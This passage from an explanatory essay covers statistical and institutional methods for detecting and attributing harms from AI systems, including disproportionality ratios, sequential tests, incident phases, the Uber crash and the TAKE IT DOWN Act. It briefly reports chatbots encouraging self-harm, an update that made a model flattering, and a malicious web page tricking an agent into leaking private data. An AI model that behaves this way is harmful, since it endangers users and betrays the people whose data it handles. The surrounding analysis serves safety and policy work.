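The reports can show an association but not a cause, so a ratio of 5 doesn't mean that companion apps make self-harm five times as likely. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) explains that drug databases lack a proper control group, miss many side effects and contain little information about how many people took each drug.

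Publicity can raise the ratio without any change in the product. Suppose newspapers cover a death linked to a companion app, and 30 more families then report self-harm from the past few years. Self-harm reports double to 60 and the ratio rises to 8.7. The European Medicines Agency also lists duplicate reports and sudden growth in use among the reasons reports can increase without a new safety problem.

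The ratio also depends on the comparison group. "All other AI products" includes route planners and CV-screening programs, which few people would connect with self-harm, so almost any product that people talk to about their feelings would have a high ratio. Comparing companion apps with general-purpose chatbots would be fairer, but if those chatbots also contribute to self-harm, the comparison will understate the problem.

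Confounding is another possible explanation. Suppose that teenagers wrote most of the reports about companion apps, and that teenagers' reports mention self-harm more often whatever the product:

| Reports from | Companion apps | Other AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 29 of 145 mention self-harm (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Adults | 1 of 55 (2%) | 100 of 9,000 (1%) |

The totals are the same as before, but the ratio among teenagers is 1, and the excess among adults depends on a single report. Age explains nearly all of the signal. The European Medicines Agency therefore recommends considering separate calculations for groups such as age bands and regions. In large databases, these have worked better than one overall calculation. Separate calculations only help with characteristics that the reports record. If lonely people are more likely to choose companion apps, and no report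 mentions loneliness, the regulator can't remove its effect in this way.

### The product still needs a name

The regulator can calculate the ratio without knowing which model version, or even which companion app, each person used. The 30 reports might involve ten apps and dozens of versions, some of which no longer exist. Because the method doesn't require identifying them, it is useful for delayed harms.

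But staff still have to put each report in the right row of the table. Suppose half of the reports about companion apps mention only "an AI chatbot", and staff file them under other products. If names are missing equally often for every kind of harm, the ratio falls only from 5 to 4.8. The regulator has fewer reports about companion apps, so it might miss a weaker signal, but it would still detect this one.

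Missing product names distort the ratio more when they are concentrated in one type of report. After a suicide, the family may be unable to unlock the phone and find out which app the person used. If 20 of the 30 self-harm reports lack the product's name for this reason, and all the other reports have it, the ratio drops to 1.7 and no longer counts as a signal under the usual rule.

A ratio for a whole class of products can hide one dangerous app among nine safe ones. The regulator can find that app only if the reports name it, and can find a dangerous update only if they give the version or at least the date.

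### Which groups does a system harm?

Reports can also show that a system harms some people more than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed a method for this. It uses reports from individuals about one known system, such as a lender's software, so it would not work on a collection of news stories about many systems. It has four steps:

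1. People who believe that the system harmed them send in reports with details such as their age and sex.
2. The operator of the database works out each group's share of everyone who dealt with the system.
3. The operator chooses a factor, β, and asks whether any group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of those people.
4. After every new report, software updates the evidence for each group and flags a group when the evidence is strong enough.

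Suppose women over 50 make up 10 per cent of the applicants a hiring program screens, and the operator sets β at 1.5. The software flags the group if it finds strong evidence that these women send more than 15 per cent of the reports.

### Checking after every report

An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable for checking reports as they arrive. If the operator runs a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate after every report and stops at the first positive result, the overall chance of a false alarm rises well above 5 per cent, because each check is another opportunity for one.

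One version of the method solves this by treating the evidence like a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with £1 and bets, before each report arrives, that it will come from a woman over 50. Each report changes the gambler's money as follows:

new amount = old amount × [1 + λ × (x − 0.15)]

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the size of the bet. With λ at 1, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.85, and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. If the group sends exactly 15 per cent of the reports, the gambler breaks even on average:

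0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1

In a game that doesn't favour the gambler, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. This follows from Ville's inequality. The operator can therefore check after every report and flag the group when the total reaches £20, with at most a 5 per cent risk of ever raising a false alarm.

If 25 of the first 100 reports come from women over 50, the £1 grows to about £24 and the software flags the group. If only 15 do, it shrinks to about a penny. The real method adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive, and the target rises with the number of groups monitored. With 29 groups and an overall false alarm risk of 10 per cent, the £1 bet on a group has to grow to £290 before the software flags that group.

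### Heart inflammation and refused mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on a case with a known answer. Some COVID-19 vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and young men have the highest risk. The researchers fed the software the American reports of myocarditis after vaccination in the order they had arrived, with 29 groups defined by age and sex.

Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after between 34 and 111 reports. The betting version with β at 2 would have flagged them after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Studies confirming that young men were the most affected group came out later. However, the researchers had the advantage of already knowing which side effect to look for. In early 2021 an operator might have learned this from doctors' published accounts of individual patients.

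Dai and colleagues then applied the method to mortgages, where an earlier investigation had found racial disparities. They used real decisions from 2019 by three large American lenders, which had refused about 183,000 applicants. They wanted to find groups that lenders often refused even though the applicants' debts were low compared with their income. No reporting system existed, so the researchers simulated who would complain. The table shows how many reports the betting version needed, on average, before it flagged its first group:

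| Who was most likely to report | β = 1.2 | β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 16,425 |
| Everyone refused, equally | 519 | 9,977 |
| Applicants with weak finances | 403 | 4,629 |

The groups flagged with β at 1.2 had a real problem, because lenders refused their financially healthy members about 1.7 times as often as average. Requiring a larger excess made the test much slower. In one of the 100 runs behind the 16,425 figure, it had raised no alarm after 40,000 reports.

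A quicker, approximate version of the test was less reliable. When applicants with weak finances did most of the reporting and β was 1.6, the groups it flagged first averaged only 1.05 times the normal risk. Those groups had sent many reports, but mostly about refusals the test was not meant to detect.

### Who chooses to report

The step from "this group reports more" to "this system harms this group more" depends on an assumption about reporting. Let *b* be the most by which the group's number of reports per harm could exceed the average. If the group's share of the reports is at least β times its share of the population, then:

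relative risk ≥ β / b

Suppose the test flags women over 50 with β at 1.75. If they send at most 25 per cent more reports per harm than average, their risk of harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If they might send twice as many, the minimum is 0.875, so their risk may not be above average at all. Someone has to estimate *b*, the limit on over-reporting, from evidence other than the reports, such as a survey that asks people whether the system harmed them and whether they reported it.

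Differences in reporting can also hide harm. If a group suffers twice as much harm but reports it half as often, it will send its expected share of the reports, and the software will not flag it. This could happen to migrants who fear the authorities. Conversely, a campaign that urges one group to complain could trigger an alarm about a system that treats everyone alike.

The second step can also be difficult because the operator has to know who dealt with the system. American lenders must disclose details of mortgage applicants, and the government tracks vaccinations by age and sex. But the operator of a database about hiring software would probably have to get the equivalent figures from the employers or the software company.

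### More danger or more press coverage?

Not knowing how many people use a system is an even bigger problem when researchers count incidents over time. In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed ways to distinguish growing danger from growing use and publicity.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow from the monitoring of epidemics. Health agencies could not count every COVID-19 infection, but they still had to judge whether an outbreak was growing or fading. The researchers propose assigning each type of AI harm to one of six phases:

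1. No evidenced occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion, with no effective controls
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the harm persists at a high level
5. Endemic and mitigated: controls have reduced it, but it still happens regularly
6. Rare and mitigated

The phase then suggests a response. A rare harm may only need watching, while one in rapid expansion needs immediate investigation. Software adjusts the incident counts for reporting delays, usage and public attention, but a panel of experts decides the phase.

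The researchers used collisions involving self-driving cars to test whether the software could do the job alone. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision and the miles driven, so the researchers had a reliable record to compare with the press reports in the AI Incident Database. The two monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers applied the same rules to both, the phases agreed in 15 per cent of months, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance.

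Press coverage can distort incident counts. In October 2023, a robotaxi from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise suspended its operations. Over the next six months, the database recorded more self-driving incidents than in the previous six, as press coverage increased. But in the mandatory reports, Cruise's collisions fell almost to zero. The rise in the database was small enough to be due to chance, but anyone relying on its counts would not have seen that a large fleet had left the road.

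The main argument for a panel is that an expert who knew about the suspension would not have made that mistake. To show how a panel might reason, Abraham and colleagues used the database's reports to identify when Waymo and Cruise expanded or withdrew. They did not test whether independent experts would reach the same conclusions.

Their second case, deepfakes, has no mandatory record to check against. After adjusting for public attention and the availability of deepfake software, they found that the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data, although the raw counts did not surge until 2023. The result held when they varied their model's settings. But they had to measure availability by how many people had bookmarked deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and this may bear little relation to how many fakes people made. The rules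 in their software put deepfakes in the "endemic and mitigated" phase, but the researchers changed this to "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the problem at a structural level.

### Adjusting the count for use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a simpler calculation. An analyst first writes a precise question that defines who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which events count as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates the total harm and the total exposure in two periods, and divides one by the other to get the harm per use. The result falls into one of four categories:

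| | Harm per use is falling | Harm per use is rising |
|---|---|---|
| Use is growing | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Use is shrinking | Receding | Concentrating |

If the estimates are too uncertain to tell, the answer is "unclassifiable".

They applied this approach to Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counted as harmful if the chatbot encouraged thoughts of either or failed to discourage them.

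| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

According to these estimates, each conversation was becoming safer, but people were having so many more of them that there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations than the year before. The category is therefore "mitigating", a name that could easily give the false impression that the problem was shrinking. Someone who saw only the second row, however, might conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

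The estimates are also less independent than the table suggests. There is no public count of harmful conversations, so the researchers multiplied the estimated number of conversations by the share of unsatisfactory replies in OpenAI's own tests. They put that share at about 60 per cent until July 2025 and 8 per cent by the end of the year, and the falling share in the last row comes directly from those figures. The tests used deliberately difficult conversations, and the researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. Their statistical model gave "mitigating" a probability of only 59 per cent, with 32 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 10 per cent for "escalating".

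Even so, the calculation is more informative than a raw count. A language model's tally of the harmful conversations described in matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one covering OpenAI's published estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking and the other an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to encourage harm. Publishing a statistic can therefore make a company appear to have caused a sudden rise in harm, and the count omits companies that publish nothing.

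The approach works least well for deliberate misuse. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams were both "unclassifiable", because criminals don't disclose how often they use AI and most failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could classify voice-cloning fraud only by using a weak measure of exposure that did not count the people criminals had targeted. If such fraud doubled, researchers using these methods could not tell whether criminals were making more calls or whether each call was more likely to succeed.

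### From a signal to a cause

Investigators can use a signal to decide where to look, but they need a different kind of study to establish the cause. For example, in 2023 Reuters counted 265 reports since 2010 of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in people taking weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy or similar medicines, according to KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*. The American drug regulator, the FDA, opened an investigation that July after receiving such reports, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

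To find out whether the drugs were the cause, the FDA reviewed 91 trials, in which 60,338 people took one of the drugs and 47,572 took a placebo. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the review found no increased risk. The Medical Letter describes another study of 2,243,138 people who had started either one of these drugs or a different kind of diabetes medicine. Those who started the weight-loss drugs were no more likely to harm themselves. In January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicide from the labels.

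An AI company could run a similar test whenever it updates a product. Suppose the maker of a companion app with 2 million users develops a version that responds better to people in crisis. The company gives it to a randomly chosen half of the users in March and to the rest in June, which is called a *staggered rollout*. From March to May, hospitals treat 60 users of the new version and 90 users of the old one for self-harm. The difference is 30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 to 54.

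Because chance decided who got the update first, loneliness and age are unlikely to explain the difference. Publicity would affect both halves equally. The company would have good evidence that the new version prevented some cases, without knowing which of the 90 people it would have helped. It would need to know only which half each user was in. The result would not show whether the app as a whole does more harm than good, since everyone in the study used it.

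Measuring the harm would be the difficult part, because the company can see conversations but not hospital records. It would need users' consent and help from health services. Counting worrying messages instead would be easier but could mislead. If the new version changes the subject whenever someone mentions self-harm, users may stop mentioning it, and the count will fall even if they are no better off.

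Many updates reach every user at once, so investigators can only compare rates of harm before and after the release. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a tolerance limit, the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania rose from 7 to 10 in every 10,000 after an update. If the rate at a similar chatbot with no update rose from 7 to 9 over the same weeks, something else probably accounts for two of the three extra cases per 10,000 users, and the update for at most about one. This assumes that the two rates would have moved together without the update, so investigators should check whether they did in the months before. The evidence against the update would be stronger if the rise began on the day of its release and ended when the company withdrew it.

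Abraham and colleagues suggest using the phases to choose which harms deserve studies of this kind. No company can stage the rollout of an anonymous open-weight model, but other organisations can still test their own defences. A bank could delay unusually large transfers by 24 hours for a random half of its customers, then compare the two halves' fraud losses after six months. That would show whether a delay protects people like the grandmother, whichever model copied the voice.

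## Which lessons require knowing the exact model?

How much people need to know about the source of a harm depends on what they want to do about it. Withdrawing or retraining a model requires knowing the exact version, but most warnings, defences and laws don't. For example, a bank can test a delay on transfers without knowing which model copied a voice, but a voice-cloning company can't repair its product until it knows the product was involved.

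### Two views of tracing

One view is that investigators should trace the cause first, because otherwise nobody knows what to fix. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, describes a model that helped decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. It rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. These patients had done better in the hospital's records because doctors always sent them straight to intensive care. A new model trained on the same records would probably have made the same mistake. The developers could correct the mistake only after someone found where the pattern came from.

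Blame can also be misplaced when no one has traced the cause. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, points out that outsiders usually can't tell which model a harmful system uses. They therefore can't tell whether someone misused an ordinary model or a developer built one to do harm. Banning a product makes sense if its developer designed it to produce fake nudes. But if a few users got around a general image generator's safeguards, the developer needs better safeguards, and a ban would mostly affect people who had done nothing wrong.

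The opposing view is that many protections work on a whole class of systems, on the channel that carries the harm, or on the victim's exposure to it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, with just under 15 million downloads. Removing one model may help the person it depicts, but thousands of others remain. Most were on a single site, Civitai, so a rule for sites that host models could affect far more of them than tracing models individually. Tracing also takes time, during which people continue to suffer the harm.

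### Seven decisions

Each view is right about some decisions. The table shows what someone has to know before making each decision, and what happens if they blame the wrong source.

| Decision | What someone has to know | Exact version needed? | Cost of a wrong attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the public | A harm is happening, and how to recognise it | No | People avoid one product and trust others that are just as risky |
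| Protect a target, such as a bank's customers | How the harm reaches them | No | Money goes on a defence against the wrong method |
| Set a rule for all providers | A kind of system can cause the harm, and a feature they share contributes to it | No | Every company bears the cost and the harm continues |
| Withdraw a version | Which version ran, and that its replacement is safer | Yes | Users lose a good product while the harmful one stays in use |
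| Retrain a model | Which version ran, and which flaw explains its behaviour | Yes | The flaw remains, and retraining may add another |
| Compensate a victim | In a lawsuit, whose system contributed to the loss; for a fund, only that the loss qualifies | Rarely | An innocent company pays |
| Deter a developer | Whose system it was, and what the developer should have done differently | Usually not | Careful companies pay for careless ones |

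A company can withdraw a version before it understands the flaw. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, although it could not say for certain which of its changes was responsible. It only needed to know which version had the problem and that the previous one was better. To avoid repeating the mistake in a later model, it had to understand the cause.

Retraining a model can waste effort if the fault is elsewhere in the system. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer service agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. If the agent makes too many requests, the order database rejects its queries, and the agent gives generic advice instead. Retraining the model would not restore its access to the database.

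A defence can work even if the fault is unknown. When a malicious web page tricks an agent into sending out private data, the developer may need to study how the system handles outside text. Ezell and colleagues note that others can meanwhile stop their agents from visiting sites known to contain malicious text.

A simple calculation shows how sure someone needs to be before acting against a particular company. Let *p* be the probability that the company's product is the source, *B* the loss that a step would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the step, which someone pays either way. The step is worth taking if:

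p × B > C, or p > C / B

Suppose investigators put the probability *p* that company A's software is behind a series of voice frauds at 49 per cent, about what the fingerprint match gave in the example with 100 possible models. If A is the source, either of two steps would prevent $1 million in losses. Requiring A to check that each speaker has agreed to have their voice copied would cost $200,000, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 20 per cent. Suspending A's service would cost $600,000 and is worthwhile only if *p* is above 60 per cent, so the evidence justifies the check but not the suspension.

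If half of the criminals would move to another website, suspending A would prevent only $500,000 in losses. The suspension would then cost more than it saved, even if A were certainly the source. The value of a bank's delay on large transfers doesn't depend on *p*.

### A crash with a complete record

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber supplied the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, with the exact software version, 2018.071.3pl, along with video and sensor data from the whole trip. Most deepfake cases lack this kind of evidence.

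According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's full report explains why the car did not stop. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a rule intended to prevent unnecessary braking delayed any response for another second. The human operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking down towards her phone and braked only after the car had hit Herzberg.

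Uber used these findings to repair the software, which required knowing both the version and the flaw. The new version kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and no longer delayed emergency braking. When Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the simulated car began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. Uber ran this test itself, but it is a much better answer to the but-for question than anyone could give in the grandmother's case.

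The NTSB's six recommendations were far less specific. In two, it asked the federal road safety regulator to make companies submit safety assessments, and to evaluate the assessments it received. In two more, it asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test, with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. It also asked an association of state vehicle agencies to encourage other states to do the same, and asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. It did not recommend changing the software that detected objects, perhaps partly because Uber had already changed it. Still, a state could adopt the recommendations whatever software a company was testing.

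Macrae reanalysed the crash using 48 documents and found 24 patterns of risk, of which only five were technological. Most of the other 19 concerned the company and its surroundings. For example, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier, staff had no authority to stop the tests if they saw a danger, and managers reportedly focused heavily on the number of miles driven. Some of the 19 also depended on details of the software, such as the one-second delay. But 23 of the documents were press reports, many based on interviews with staff, and they described problems that no vehicle log would contain.

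Macrae's framework is based on one unusually well-documented crash, and Macrae calls it provisional. The split between five technological patterns and 19 others also depends on how Macrae defined the patterns. For both reasons, the split is not good evidence that technical causes account for about a fifth of AI failures in general.

The crash also shows that finding a lesson can require more information than applying it. Without the exact version and its log, investigators might never have learned that the software discarded a pedestrian's history. After they published this finding, any other company could check its own cars for the same fault, even if it had never used Uber's software.

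### A law that doesn't depend on the generator

American legislators acted against sexual deepfakes without this kind of evidence. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) traces the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act to cases in October 2023 in which classmates used "nudify" tools on photos of two high school students. The students' families asked Congress to act, and the bill became law on 19 May 2025.

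The TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that the law covers both authentic and synthetic images, and that online platforms' duties began a year later. Platforms must now remove a reported image within 48 hours and make a reasonable effort to remove identical copies, according to NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. A victim who wants a picture removed therefore needs only to find it and report it to the platform, without identifying the model or proving that AI was involved.

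Early evidence on whether the law works is discouraging. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined activity on other sites after the act passed and MrDeepfakes, a large website for such material, shut down. It compared that activity with a statistical estimate of what would have happened without these events. Activity did not fall for any sustained period, and remained at or above the estimate on every site. Some sites gained new contributors, who may have moved there from MrDeepfakes. The researchers found no evidence that the sites were taking images down.

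However, the study appeared in February 2026, three months before platforms had to start removing images. It also can't separate the effect of the law from that of the website's closure. On one site, posting had begun to rise before either event, so something else probably contributed.

NCOSE, which campaigned for the law, reports in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* that federal agencies have since seized two web domains that distributed AI-generated sexual images. But victims may have trouble using the new process. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* found that platforms' reporting forms vary widely and can be hard to find. A good test of the removal duty would compare how long reported images stayed online before and after May 2026.

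Acting without tracing the source can still harm the wrong people. Miers accepts that these images do serious harm but calls the act "a weapon of mass censorship". With only 48 hours to decide, a platform may remove a lawful picture rather than risk a penalty. The act applies to sharing, so it does little to stop people from making the images in private. A rule for companies that host or sell the generators could do more to prevent that, but regulators would need to know which products people use to make the images.

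### How aviation separates learning from blame

Aviation has separate processes for investigating accidents and for collecting reports of hazards. After a crash, investigators trace the cause in detail. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes its job as determining the probable cause and recommending ways to prevent future accidents. Claimants can't use the agency's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use the facts its investigators collected.

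Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can also report hazards that have not caused a crash, through a confidential system NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names from reports, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use a report to punish anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If several pilots nearly turn onto the wrong runway at the same airport, the airport can improve its signs without deciding which pilots were careless.

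Macrae explains that fear of punishment can stop individuals and companies from sharing safety information. In aviation, therefore, data shared to improve safety may not be used to punish the people who provided it. Prosecutors and courts can still hold people responsible, but they have to conduct their own inquiries.

Crash investigation would be difficult to copy for AI because no single agency covers all AI systems. The NTSB could investigate Uber's software because it was driving a car on a public road, but the agency has no similar role when a chatbot user dies or a hiring program rejects qualified applicants. Even after a road crash, the NTSB can only make recommendations, as AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash* notes.

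AI also changes faster than aircraft. An airliner may stay in service for decades, so a repair can protect passengers for a long time. The NTSB took 20 months to publish its report on the Uber crash. A company that updates its chatbot every month would have replaced the model about 20 times in that time. Findings about how the company tests its updates would probably still be useful, even if findings about the original model were not.

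Macrae argues that a company should not expand its use of a system faster than it can investigate the surprises. Uber's testing had reportedly outgrown its ability to review incidents, and a few days before the crash a manager advised colleagues not to drive the cars more than necessary. Expanding more slowly would hurt a company competing to release products first, but would give it more time to learn from each version before replacing it.

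Confidential hazard reporting fits AI better, because a report can be useful before anyone knows the cause or the model. The nonprofit MITRE already runs a site where companies can confidentially report problems such as voice cloning and tampering with models, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Pilots are trained to recognise a near miss, and protection from punishment gives them a reason to report it. But ordinary users may not notice that an AI system has misled them, and criminals won't report their own frauds.

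### When companies are afraid to write things down

McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the threat of lawsuits discourages AI companies, which know the most about AI failures, from recording what caused them. McGregor explains that engineers need a detailed and honest account of a failure to prevent another one, but this is also the record a claimant's lawyer would most like to find, and a court may order the company to hand it over.

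Recent cases make this fear understandable. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents' complaint cites the 377 messages that OpenAI's systems had flagged for self-harm. If OpenAI had never looked for such messages, the family would have had less to cite.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. He suggests that governments begin with security incidents, because governments already have systems for sharing information about software weaknesses and companies are less likely to resist. He draws on eight years of cataloguing AI incidents and on consulting work with researchers and governments, but doesn't measure how many records companies have avoided making.

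In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, one critic of broad reporting requirements warns that they could lead to litigation. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, argues that a well-designed system would reduce companies' legal risk, because companies that are sued have to show that they acted reasonably. A company could use a record of finding and fixing problems in its defence, but the record would help much less if it showed that managers had known about a danger and done nothing.

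The main objection to protecting these records is that victims may need them. If a company could make every document about a failure secret by sending it to a lawyer, someone injured by its product might never be able to prove the cause. The public would also lose information. It learned from court filings that Meta had stopped its experiment on the effects of leaving Facebook, a fact that a broad secrecy rule might have hidden.

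A reasonable compromise is to protect the analysis but not the facts, as American law does for air crash investigations. An engineer could then write "we should have tested this update on teenagers" in a safety review without a claimant being able to quote it in court. The claimant could still obtain the conversation, the model version, the test results and the dates. Companies would still have an incentive to keep poor logs, so they would also need a legal duty to keep good ones.

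### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Even a full investigation may leave people unsure whom to blame. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, which is that when many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Uber's engineers wrote the braking rules, its managers reduced the number of operators, and Arizona allowed the tests with little oversight. The NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

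The legal consequences were less evenly spread. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. The Independent reported that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

One reply to Thompson's problem is that people can be responsible for their own contributions without anyone being responsible for the whole result. The operator should have watched the road, and the managers should have expected that someone alone in a car that usually drove itself would lose concentration. That reply works only if investigators can find out who did what. Richards and colleagues point out that with deepfakes, some contributors hide the identity of others, as when a social media platform allows anonymous posts.

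The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in 2004, the *responsibility gap*. If a machine learns from experience, its maker may be unable to predict or control what it will do. Matthias argued that blaming the maker would then be unfair, and the machine can't be held responsible either.

A common reply is that people can still be responsible for choosing to release a machine they can't fully predict. Uber's operators regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, so the company had good reason to prepare for that danger, even if its engineers didn't foresee the exact sequence of wrong classifications. The reply is weaker when nobody could reasonably have expected the kind of harm that occurred. Blaming the developer would then be unfair, although the law could still require it to pay the victim.
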